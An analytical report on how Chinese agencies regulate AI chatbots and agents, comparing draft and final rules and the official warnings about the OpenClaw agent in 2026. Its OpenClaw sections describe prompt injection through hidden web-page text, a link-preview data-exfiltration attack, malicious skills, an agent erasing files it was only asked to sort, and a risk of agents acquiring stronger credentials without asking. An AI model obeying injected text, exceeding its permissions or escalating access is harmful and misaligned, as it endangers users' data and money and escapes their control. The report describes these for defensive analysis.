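Enforcement campaigns have so far mostly hit chatbots. On 26 June 2026, CAC's Shanghai office announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant "agents" from platforms, according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). Violations on such platforms included fake official accounts and vulgar role play, and one company removed agents that helped with sports gambling, the article reports. Most of the 14,000 were therefore probably custom chatbot characters.

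CAC's strongest legal power over task agents still comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers the personal data an assistant reads from a user's screen, though it isn't specific to AI.

### What other agencies see, and when

A CAC draft passes through other ministries twice. In Sheehan's reconstruction, one bureau inside CAC writes the text with outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred. The bureau sends it to the rest of CAC and then to other ministries before CAC publishes it for comment. After the comment period, CAC revises the text and circulates it among the ministries again. Often the first public version carries only CAC's name and the final version carries the names of several agencies.

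The published draft may therefore already contain concessions to MIIT or the police. Comparing it with the final text can show only what changed in the later rounds, when companies and the public were also commenting.

The first comparison is between the draft and final measures on generative AI. CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final measures came out on 10 July. The table uses DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and AGORA's translation of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

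| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | CAC | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry, and the education, science and broadcasting authorities | Six more bodies |
| Scope | Services to the public, no exemptions | Services to the public; exemption for research and in-house use | Softer |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values | None |
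| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability | Softer |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to increase these qualities | Softer |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Softer |
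| Prohibited output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop, remove, correct and report it; no deadline | Mixed |
| User data | Ban on profiling users from their input | No explicit ban on profiling; ban on collecting unnecessary data | Mostly softer |
| Overreliance and addiction | Measures to protect all users | Measures to protect minors | Softer |
| Services from abroad | No clause | CAC can have other bodies block them | Harder |
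| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Softer |

The draft's accuracy clause was nearly impossible to meet because language models generate false information, and a strict reading would have barred every chatbot from the market. The final version kept the clauses on political content, the provider's responsibility for what its model produces, and the provider's duty to label images and video.

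In practice, CAC regained some of what it had conceded on filing. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, eleven companies had completed filings and received approval to serve the public. They could not tell whether all eleven had to file. Some may have filed to avoid trouble later, which serves CAC's purposes equally well.

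### The rules on human-like AI

The second comparison begins with the draft of 27 December 2025, which was open for comment until 25 January 2026. It uses City-Yuwa's translation of the final text.

| Subject | CAC draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | CAC | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, MPS and SAMR | Four more bodies |
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only *continuing* emotional interaction; exemptions for customer service, work, study and research tools | Softer |
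| Encouraged uses | Culture and company for older people, after proof of safety | Childcare and support for particular groups added; no proof of safety in this clause | Softer |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the chat and the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | "Necessary measures" such as assistance; same duty to alert | Softer |
| Monitoring users | Assess users' emotions and dependence | Identify safety risks that users face | Softer |
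| Older users | Ban on imitating their relatives or other specific people | Guidance and prominent risk warnings | Softer |
| Minors: virtual partners and relatives | Guardian's consent | Complete ban | Harder |
| Minors: other human-like services | Guardian's consent at any age | Parent's or guardian's consent under 14 | Softer |
| Content for minors | No separate clause | Ban on content that may cause unsafe imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits | Harder |
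| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information | Softer |
| Safety assessment | Required at 1m registered or 100,000 monthly users, among other triggers | Same thresholds; provincial CAC offices share reports with other departments | More agencies see them |
| Fines where other laws are silent | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 if harm to life or health results | Harder |

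In the newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) concludes that the final version is easier on industry overall than the draft but tougher on child protection. That is true of the ban on virtual partners, but the consent rules became looser for older teenagers. Under the draft, a 16-year-old needed a guardian's permission for any emotional companion. The final text bans virtual partners for 16-year-olds but lets them use other emotional companions without permission.

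Fines were dropped from the 2023 text, but the 2026 text includes them. CAC and its partners set them at the maximum the State Council allows for departmental rules. In serious cases, the 2026 measures also allow an order to stop providing the service, which would cost a large company far more than the fines.

### Did the other agencies cause the changes?

The best-documented case of another agency influencing a CAC text is older than both of these. Between the draft and final versions of the recommendation algorithm rules in 2021, SAMR joined as a co-signer and a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared. Sheehan thinks SAMR most likely asked for the clause in return for its signature. SAMR was running an antitrust campaign against the big platforms at the time, and CAC had no obvious reason to add the clause itself. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the official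 order records only that a CAC meeting approved the rules on 16 November 2021 and that the other three bodies agreed to them.

Some of the 2023 changes can also be linked to particular agencies. The science ministry signed the final measures, which add the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023), the new signatories wanted a role in AI regulation. The final text also adds passages on sharing computing power and opening public data, which match the work of NDRC and MIIT. But the draft already supported home-grown algorithms and frameworks, so CAC could write promotional language without a co-signer.

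The clearest signs of other agencies' influence on the 2026 rules are in the provisions on who holds power. The draft mentioned "relevant departments", while the final text names NDRC, MIIT, the police and SAMR as supervisors alongside CAC. NDRC, MIIT and the police may summon a company's boss after a security incident. MIIT and the police share CAC's power to fine. The other departments also gain access to the assessment reports. The agencies that gained from these provisions probably asked for them.

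It is harder to tell who was responsible for softening the duties. Companies had an obvious interest in dropping the human takeover requirement, which would have meant paying staff to stand by for millions of users. Sun and Zeng link the 2023 changes to comments from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes under bodies such as MIIT. MIIT could therefore have influenced the text through its institutes' comments as well as its signature. But Sun and Zeng infer the link from public statements that resemble the later changes, and CAC might have made the same changes on its own once it saw that nobody could comply.

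The State Council is another possible cause. Its AI Plus document called for faster development of companion apps, as Dong and Wang (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. NDRC coordinates that programme, but CAC is also bound by it and didn't need prompting from NDRC to follow it. No published evidence shows that a ministry forced CAC to drop a particular duty.

### Why Doubao and Qwen dropped their characters

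The largest chat apps reacted before the human-like rules took effect on 15 July 2026. On the night of Friday 3 July, Doubao told users that its "agent" feature would go offline on the 15th because of "product function adjustments". Alibaba's Qwen followed the next morning. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 10 July Qwen would disable "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created ones, and on the 15th its remaining "agent" functions. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

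The shutdown covered custom chatbot characters that the companies and their users had built, but not the software that operates a phone or places an order. ByteDance had launched a paid Doubao subscription with task-agent functions in June, and went ahead with its phone assistant after the shutdown.

Qwen's wording, "humanlike interactive", echoes the title of the rules, while Doubao did not mention regulation. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator whom Ma and Zhang quote, thought the companies wanted to prevent third parties from abusing the agents and to spend less on businesses with little commercial potential. Both explanations can be true, since new compliance costs make a weak product easier to abandon.

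The rules did not require a total shutdown. Adults may still have virtual partners, and a character that only teaches English is probably exempt. But an app with many user-made characters would have to work out which ones offered continuing emotional interaction. For those characters, it would have to check users' ages, intervene in crises, send reminders every two hours and submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office. Removing everything was simpler, but users protested on social media, some because they were losing long-standing companions.

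The episode suggests that a CAC rule can have a large effect even after other agencies and companies have softened it. The exemptions mattered less than they appeared to on paper because the companies did not want to apply them. Something similar could happen to task agents if CAC ever imposes a duty on them that is expensive to check case by case.

### Writing standards for agents

CAC has not issued a binding rule for task agents. It has instead worked through standards, mainly those of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. A standard can tell companies how to comply with a rule that carries penalties. In 2023, while CAC was finishing the generative AI measures, TC260 listed 48 planned national standards. Three dealt with generative AI and, according to Sun and Zeng, were meant to shape how CAC would enforce the measures.

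TC260 turned to agents in spring 2026, after the spread of OpenClaw led CNCERT/CC and others to issue warnings. Its 90-page report, which AI Safety in China summarises, divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and proposes countermeasures for 11 security threats across the four. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. For the shopping assistant, a perception threat might be a product page with hidden instructions to buy something else, and an action threat might be a payment the user never approved.

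The report also covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system. AI Safety in China interprets these as signs of some concern about losing control of agents.

TC260 proposes eight new standards and wants six of them within one or two years. The first on the list is a general security framework for agents. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and classifying uses by the security they need. The classification could matter most to consumers, because it might separate an agent that summarises emails from one that can spend money. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, belongs to TC260's new working group on AI safety, so it has inside knowledge of the committee but also some interest in presenting the committee's work as important.

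The standard on connections would bring TC260 into an area where MIIT is already active with its identity codes for agent phones. A phone maker would have to satisfy both TC260's security requirements and MIIT's notice on network access.

On 14 September 2026, the government released a broader document, version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. AI Safety in China attributes it to TC260. The first version, in 2024, dealt with risks in AI systems and their use, and the second added wider effects such as those on jobs and ethics. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents because they can carry out tasks by themselves, and that what they do online can now have real-world effects. The framework also calls for tighter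 management of open-source software and the supply chain. OpenClaw exposed these parts of the problem, and removing apps from app stores does little to address them.

The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores its advice on agents breaks no rule. But Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they manage risks from AI products. If the company's agent then empties someone's account, CAC can cite the precautions in the framework that the company ignored.

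## How did the emergency response bodies react when OpenClaw spread in spring 2026?

Technical bodies that track cyberattacks and software flaws were the first to respond officially to OpenClaw. They began warning about it in early February 2026, three months before the national policy on agents. By late March they had published advice for private users, companies, cloud providers and developers, mostly on how to run it more safely. State offices and banks reportedly went further and restricted their own staff's use of it.

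### Who the bodies answer to

| Body | Answers to | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| CNCERT/CC | CAC | Monitors attacks on Chinese networks and coordinates the response |
| NVDB | MIIT | Collects reports of flaws in software and devices, and issues warnings |
| CNNVD | An evaluation centre linked to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Catalogues software flaws |
| National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center | Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Analyses viruses and other malicious software |

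CNCERT/CC used to belong to MIIT, but a 2018 reorganisation of Party and state bodies moved the centre that runs it to the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the same organisation as CAC. MIIT kept the job of supporting the centre's infrastructure. Rachel Cheung describes CNCERT/CC in The Wire China as an agency under the cyberspace regulator. CNCERT/CC's warnings about OpenClaw therefore came from CAC's side of the government, while the NVDB's came from MIIT's.

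CNNVD's link to state security is less official. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which runs the database, presents itself as a testing organisation, but foreign security researchers generally treat it as an arm of the MSS. CNCERT/CC also runs a vulnerability database, the CNVD. China has three national databases with nearly the same name, each run by a different part of the state.

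### What an advisory can compel

Advisories create no penalties, so CNCERT/CC cannot use one to fine a user for running OpenClaw with the wrong settings, and the NVDB's safety tips cannot require Tencent to withdraw an installer.

However, since September 2021, rules from MIIT, CAC and MPS have required makers of software and devices to report flaws in their products to MIIT's platform within two days of learning of them. These rules are easier to apply to a Chinese company that sells its own version of OpenClaw than to an open-source project started by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Cloud companies also need telecoms licences from MIIT, so they have reason to take the ministry's advice seriously.

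Employers can turn official advice into an order for their staff without any new rule. A bank manager, for example, can read a warning one day and forbid staff to install OpenClaw the next.

### Lobster fever

OpenClaw came out in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the NVDB issued its first warning on 5 February 2026, about "relatively high security risks" in some versions. At that point the program was still mainly for people who could set it up themselves.

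Chinese companies soon made OpenClaw much easier to install. Caixin Global's *In Depth: OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that Tencent's cloud business built a one-click installation template and connected OpenClaw to Tencent's chat apps. In March, Alibaba launched a phone app for people who couldn't code, and Baidu offered a version that ran in a web browser. Xiaomi began testing its own phone agent on 6 March.

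People queued outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw. A Guiyang evening newspaper put the crowd at a thousand, while Bloomberg's *China's OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi's approach to regulate AI* (2026), published in The Star, reported hundreds. Technicians charged 500 yuan (about $70) to install the program at a customer's home, the Guiyang newspaper reported, and some customers had already paid 199 yuan to have it removed.

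Local governments were announcing OpenClaw subsidies in the same weeks. Longhua published its draft on 10 March, and CNCERT/CC issued its warning that evening.

CNCERT/CC described OpenClaw's default security settings as "extremely fragile", according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). Anyone who found a way in could easily take full control of the computer. CNCERT/CC named four dangers: hidden instructions in web pages, misunderstood commands that lead the agent to delete important data, malicious add-ons, and known flaws that attackers could exploit (The Hacker News, 2026). It also warned that an attack in finance or energy could paralyse entire business systems.

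The NVDB published its "six dos and six don'ts" for limiting OpenClaw a day later, on 11 March. It wrote them with agent makers, security firms and the operators of vulnerability platforms. On the same day, the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, encouraged people to use OpenClaw by offering every user 10 million free tokens for it, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

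### Bans for state employees

Also on 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw in recent days (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, The Star, 2026). Some notices barred employees from installing the program on office computers or on personal phones connected to the company's network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval beforehand, and several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it.

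Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed people, and the notices are not public. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The part about banks has some independent support. Bank employees told Liao and Chen (2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*) that internal bank networks strictly restricted such tools, although some brokerages were experimenting with them for research and reports.

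Nobody has identified the authority behind the notices. Bloomberg asked MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the big state companies, and neither replied immediately. heise's *AI bot hype in China* (2026) attributes the workplace advice partly to CNCERT/CC, but Jiang's account of its public alert mentions only precautions for institutions and individuals. The Wire China later wrote that regulators had banned OpenClaw for employees of state companies and government agencies, but Bloomberg had originally reported that some notices left room for approved use.

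These bans worked through employment, so they had no effect on private users. Some private employers were cautious too. Yin Tongyue, chairman of the carmaker Chery, told Bloomberg he had asked staff to wait until the company could train them.

### More warnings, and a longer guide

Several other bodies issued warnings over the following days. By 12 March the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, an institute under MIIT, had issued an alert for factories, reproduced in full in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026). The centre said that an agent on an engineer's workstation could send faulty commands to a production line. On 13 March an information centre under the police ministry warned that many copies of OpenClaw were open to the public internet.

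The National Internet Finance Association, a self-regulatory body for the industry, issued the finance warning on Sunday 15 March. *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector* (Du, 2026) describes the association as backed by the central bank. The association was worried about theft, mistaken trades and unclear liability when an agent buys the wrong investment. It also warned of scammers who offer to install the program and use the access to steal.

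English summaries made the advice to consumers sound stricter than it was. MLex's *China industry body warns of security, fraud risks from OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reported that the association had urged consumers not to install OpenClaw on devices they used for financial services. In the full text, which GMT8Press (2026) published in English translation, the association asked them to be "extremely cautious" and explained what to do if they installed it anyway. It firmly advised only financial companies not to install OpenClaw, and only on devices that handled work such as customer data, transfers and trades.

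About a week after CNCERT/CC's first alert, the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". It added a warning that hijacked agents could spread disinformation on social media, a concern that suits an intelligence service. AI Safety in China reports that posts about the manual drew more than a million views on Xiaohongshu, a social network, and that WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the CNCERT/CC warning more than 100,000 times. It is unknown how many people changed their settings in response.

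On 22 March CNCERT/CC and the Cyberspace Security Association of China, an industry body in CAC's system, released a longer guide. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that it gave separate advice to individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. The two bodies asked cloud providers to carry out security assessments, strengthen the basic protection of their servers and check their supply chains. Cloud providers were the most useful audience, since one change to a one-click installer could protect thousands of users who would never read a guide. The AI Industry Alliance also focused on cloud companies and began testing their OpenClaw services. TC260 drafted a practice guide that ran from installation to removal.

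CNNVD recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, according to *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026), a Xinhua report on the Hunan provincial government's website. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* (2026) had counted at least 110 between the program's launch and the end of February. On those figures, CNNVD recorded about as many vulnerabilities in two weeks as had been counted in the program's first three to four months.

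The comparison is rough because the counting methods clearly differ. In mid-March the industrial security centre gave a figure of just over 80, lower than the college's earlier count. A popular program also attracts more people looking for flaws, and finding a flaw is the first step to repairing it. The 111 entries explain why users had to follow the advice to "install the latest version" repeatedly, but they don't show that OpenClaw became more dangerous in April.

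### How an agent goes wrong

A Shanghai consultant surnamed Luo told The Wire China about trying QClaw, Tencent's tool for controlling OpenClaw through WeChat. Luo asked it to sort some files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents, including client reports. "I will not let AI touch my work computer again," Luo said.

Luo lost the reports because the agent misinterpreted a command and had excessive permissions. It could permanently delete files, although it only needed to sort them into folders. No hacker was involved. Requiring a second confirmation before any deletion would probably have saved the reports. The NVDB recommended such a confirmation for deleting files, sending data and changing system settings.

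An exposed instance is a copy of the program that strangers can reach over the internet. OpenClaw has a control channel through which its owner gives it instructions. Older versions accepted connections from any address by default, according to Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* (2026). The police ministry's centre warned that remote access needed no authentication. A stranger who found the channel could then use the agent with all the owner's permissions. The university cited monitoring data showing more than 340,000 exposed instances worldwide. In February, the college in Xiamen had cited 135,000, a figure from the American security firm SecurityScorecard.

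Skills are add-ons that teach the agent a new task, such as booking a restaurant. Users download them from online markets such as ClawHub, and a skill can contain code that runs on the user's computer. Snyk, a security company in Boston, found critical security problems in 13 percent of the skills on two popular markets, according to The Wire China. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center found many fake skill packages carrying Trojans, which are harmful programs that appear useful. The NVDB advised users to avoid any skill that requires downloading a ZIP file, running a script or typing a password.

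Prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions, is harder for a user to notice. An agent's language model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the page's. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a page that an agent may read, for instance in white letters on a white background.

In February, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack of this kind, according to The Hacker News. The hidden text makes the agent post a chat message with a link to the attacker's website, with the user's private data inside the address. Apps such as Telegram and Discord automatically fetch a preview of any link, and that request sends the data to the attacker even if the user never clicks on anything.

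These weaknesses make each other worse. A hidden instruction can make an agent empty an account if the agent holds the payment password, but it does little harm if the agent can see only one folder and cannot reach the internet. An agent that shops for its owner needs all three parts of what one security researcher, whom Bloomberg did not name, called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

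### Comparing the advice

The table's entry for CNCERT/CC's first warning is based on The Hacker News and Jiang, the entry for the NVDB advice on its full Chinese text, and the other entries on Huanqiu, GMT8Press and Cui.

| Advisory | Audience | Main risks | Measures | Did it tell private users to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT/CC, 10 March | Institutions and individuals | Hidden web instructions, mistaken deletion, malicious skills, known flaws | Keep the control channel off the internet, isolate the program, don't store passwords unencrypted, use trusted skills | No |
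| NVDB, 11 March | State bodies, companies, individuals | Set out for four uses: office work, software operations, personal assistant, financial trading | Official latest version, minimum permissions, confirmation of risky actions, activity logs | No |
| Industrial security centre, by 12 March | Industrial companies | Faulty production commands, leaked designs, attacks spreading through company networks | No system-level permissions as a rule, separation from control networks | Not addressed to them |
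| Internet finance association, 15 March | Financial companies and their customers | Theft, mistaken trades, unclear liability, data breaches, fraud | Companies: keep it off devices that handle customer data or money. Consumers: grant no access to financial services | No, but "extremely cautious" |
| CNCERT/CC and the cyberspace association, 22 March | Individuals, companies, cloud providers, developers | Insecure installation and use | Individuals: dedicated device or isolated environment, no administrator rights, no sensitive personal data | No, but not on an everyday work computer |

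The March guide comes closest to discouraging ordinary use, though it doesn't forbid it. Someone who followed its advice to keep all sensitive personal data away from OpenClaw could not let it pay for a rice cooker, and many people don't have the spare computer it recommends. Ryan Xie, a teacher in the southern city of Jiangmen, told Bloomberg about running the program in a sealed-off part of the computer because of security worries. CNCERT/CC advised roughly the same thing, but people who pay a stranger 500 yuan to install OpenClaw are unlikely to know how to do it.

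The NVDB asked users to switch on reminders for updates, while CNCERT/CC asked them to switch off automatic updates for skills. The two recommendations are consistent because updating the main program closes known security holes, but an automatic update to a skill can bring in malicious code from a developer who had behaved well until then.

A few months later, the NVDB used harsher language about an American product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. On 8 July it warned of a "security backdoor" in some versions and told users to check their systems immediately and uninstall the tool or upgrade it. ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the allegation that the software could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without consent. Anthropic had not responded to the news agency AFP.

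The two cases differ in more than nationality. The NVDB alleged that a company had built a secret channel into Claude Code, whereas OpenClaw's problems were mostly weak settings and flaws that anyone could inspect. It is also easier to tell people to stop using Claude Code, which is not officially available in China, than OpenClaw, which Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are all selling.

### Rivals, or colleagues with different jobs?

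At least half a dozen bodies warned about OpenClaw within two weeks. One explanation is that they were competing for authority over a new field. No law had made any agency responsible for AI agents, and a body that became the recognised authority early could expect a larger role in later rules, standards and budgets. CNCERT/CC and the NVDB published overlapping lists of precautions a day apart rather than a joint text, and the NVDB advised users to follow its own alerts.

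MIIT has cared before about who learns of a software flaw first. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the code. MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

The other explanation is an ordinary division of labour. The police warned about exposed computers, the finance association about money, the industrial centre about factories and state security about disinformation. The industrial centre referred its readers to the NVDB's advice, which is weak evidence for this explanation because both belong to MIIT. But the finance association, which is close to the central bank, cited both the NVDB and CNCERT/CC, so it was treating their warnings as complementary.

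The agencies also worked together on standards. On 20 March, in the middle of the episode, TC260 announced a new working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, its vice-chairs come from CNCERT/CC, CAICT, a police ministry institute and the evaluation centre that runs CNNVD. This membership is consistent with either cooperation or competition, because competing agencies also want seats on the same committee.

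The Log4j case also weakens the competition argument. MIIT, CNVD and CNNVD issued separate warnings about that flaw, though they were not competing over a new field of regulation at the time. Parallel warnings seem to be normal when serious software problems appear in China. Agencies also have a reason to protect themselves, since publishing a warning takes almost no effort, while an agency that stayed silent would look negligent if millions of people lost their savings. That motive would produce a burst of similar advisories even without rivalry or planning.

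The bodies agreed about the dangers of OpenClaw and gave compatible advice, so the spring warnings look more like routine work than a contest. They don't rule out competition over what came next, such as the requirements for agent phones.

The subsidies don't show a conflict between these bodies either, because local governments offered them while central bodies and national associations issued the warnings. The two policies could also fit together. Longgang's subsidy for a "lobster box" would help users follow CNCERT/CC's later advice to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device. Promoters in Beijing also accepted part of the security argument. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration under NDRC, said a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator" and not just a flashy executor.

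The agencies' March publications are not evidence of conflict. Such evidence would include one agency certifying a version of OpenClaw that another was telling people to remove, or a leaked draft or an official's account of one body trying to block or delay another's warning. Signs of planned cooperation would include an agreed schedule for the alerts, or a rule that any flaw reported to one database must reach the others within a fixed time.

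Outside researchers could partly test the last point, because CNVD and CNNVD both publish entries. They could check how many of the 111 flaws from April appeared in both databases and how many days apart. Long gaps would suggest that the agencies were keeping information to themselves, while quick and complete matches would support the division of labour. Matching entries alone would not settle the question, because both sets may come from the same international lists.

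## How does the May 2026 policy on agents divide the work between agencies?

The three bodies that signed the Implementation Opinions on 8 May 2026 assigned little work to specific agencies. The policy has 38 numbered items, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, and only item 11 gives a task to a named regulator. It puts CAC and each sector's regulator in charge of agents in sensitive fields, and relies on companies and platforms to manage agents for entertainment and office work.

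### What the 38 items cover

| Part of the policy | Items | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical foundations | 1–4 | 4 | Models, development tools, standards, a possible registry of agents |
| Security and governance | 5–14 | 10 | Limits on agents' decisions, supply chains, tiers of regulation, self-regulation |
| Uses | 15–33 | 19 | Research (2), industry (5), consumption (3), public welfare (4), government and public order (5) |
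| Building the industry | 34–38 | 5 | Open source, app stores for agents, pilots, support for companies abroad |

About a quarter of the policy's items deal with security and governance, and the rest mostly promote agents. The policy is therefore roughly a promotional document, but its items are not equally important. Item 11 could determine whether a company may offer a financial agent at all, while item 20 supports agents that advise farmers on pests.

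Some items also don't match their headings. Item 2, under technical foundations, calls for tools that detect and block an agent's misbehaviour, while item 12, under security, calls for building up an industry of testers and consultants. Some promotional items fall outside the promoting ministries' work. Item 28 encourages agents that moderate content and guide public opinion, which is CAC's work, and item 31 supports agents for public security. No item comes with a budget, so the list doesn't show where money will go. But nearly every ministry can find its own sector among the 19 uses and cite the policy when it wants to run a pilot.

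Only item 22 is devoted to consumer agents. It supports agents for online shopping, navigation, bill payment and office work, and calls for them to carry out tasks across apps and devices such as phones, cars and household robots. A few other items, such as those on tourist guides and tutoring, partly concern consumers.

### Which decisions stay with the user

Item 6 matters most to someone whose phone assistant does the shopping. It separates decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. The user must keep the right to know what the agent does on its own and the final say over it, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.

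Item 6 doesn't assign specific decisions to these categories. In a grocery order, the agent could presumably choose between two brands of milk, payment might need authorisation, and connecting a new bank account might be for the user alone. A phone maker could sort these decisions differently and still cite item 6. The item calls for defining the boundaries but doesn't say who should do it.

The difference between an authorised decision and an autonomous one depends on what counts as authorisation. If a user can authorise payments of up to 200 yuan by ticking a box during set-up, the agent can buy groceries for years without asking again, and its authorised decisions look much like autonomous ones. If the user has to approve every order, the agent saves less effort. The value of the "final say" depends on when the user can exercise it. A shopper can cancel a grocery order until the shop starts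 packing it, but cannot easily take back a transfer to a fraudster, so the final say means little for transfers unless it comes before the payment.

Geopolitechs compares the clause with European discussions of "meaningful human control" and expects ordinary product features, such as sending emails or submitting government forms, to raise regulatory questions.

An agent can also break item 6 without the user noticing. On 6 November 2026 the China Academy of Industrial Internet, an institute under MIIT, published a list of ten risks from agents. According to a People's Daily Online commentary on Eastmoney, one risk is that an agent looks for a more powerful credential and uses it to continue its task without asking the user. There is then no record of approval, because nobody approved the action. Item 7 calls for verifiable and traceable records of what agents do, possibly using blockchain,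 but only in "key application scenarios", which are unlikely to include buying groceries.

### Who decides what is sensitive

Item 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which uses to allow and apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the item relies on companies' own compliance assessments, reporting of information, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

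This is CAC's clearest gain from the policy, because it gives CAC a say in every sector, while a health or transport regulator has a say only in its own. NDRC and MIIT signed the policy but have no named role in item 11. MIIT could still take part as the relevant regulator for telecoms or manufacturing.

However, item 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors or state who should do so. CAC is the likely author of such a list, because it has to work with the sector regulators on the permitted uses anyway. Item 3 may indicate which sectors would be included, since it supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. It omits finance, but Geopolitechs expects stricter requirements for agents in finance, energy, government services and the courts. That is a reasonable guess, since mistakes in those fields can have serious consequences.

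Shopping is in neither of item 11's groups. Item 22 promotes it, which suggests the drafters saw it as fairly harmless. But shopping agents handle money, and an online shop can also sell medicine.

The policy mentions recalls, but SAMR, which runs China's recall systems for cars and consumer goods, didn't sign it. SAMR already treats a remote software update that fixes a defect in a car as a recall. An agent recall could work the same way, with the maker withdrawing a version or sending out a fix. Recalling OpenClaw would be much harder, because there may be no company in China to receive the order.

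### From groceries to an investment fund

A phone assistant that orders a user's groceries every week probably counts as lower-risk under item 11. Its maker would assess it, report information to a recipient the item doesn't specify, and follow the app store's rules. CAC and SAMR keep the powers they had before May.

The user then asks the same assistant to invest 20,000 yuan of savings for a higher return than the bank pays. Two more regulators become relevant. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) supervises investment funds, and the National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) supervises banks and insurers. The table is based on the assumption that finance is a sensitive sector.

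| What the agent does | Likely treatment under item 11 | Who gains a say | What item 11 leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders groceries | Lower-risk | The maker and the app store | Who receives the maker's reports |
| Explains what a money-market fund is | Uncertain | Perhaps nobody new | Whether talking about finance is already a financial use |
| Recommends a particular fund | Sensitive | CAC and CSRC | Whether the company must file the whole assistant or only this function |
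| Fills in the seller's questionnaire on the user's tolerance for risk | Sensitive | CAC and CSRC, or NFRA for a bank's own product | Whether the user has to answer in person |
| Buys the fund | Sensitive | The same regulators, and the central bank through the payment company | How explicit the user's authorisation must be |
| Switches to another fund a month later | Sensitive | The same regulators | Whether the original request still covers this |

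The hardest question is when the assistant moves from one tier to the other. Item 11 classifies uses, but a general-purpose agent can switch from a lower-risk use to a sensitive one mid-conversation. Regulators could require the maker to file the assistant before it handles any financial request, or require the assistant to refuse such requests. They could also put the duty on the fund seller whose app the assistant operates. Item 11 is compatible with all three options.

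The older financial rules are firmer. A 2018 document on asset management from the central bank and other financial regulators requires a licence for investment advice that uses AI. It also bars non-financial companies from using automated advisers to enter asset management indirectly. ByteDance therefore could not let Doubao recommend funds without a licence, though it might work with a licensed company.

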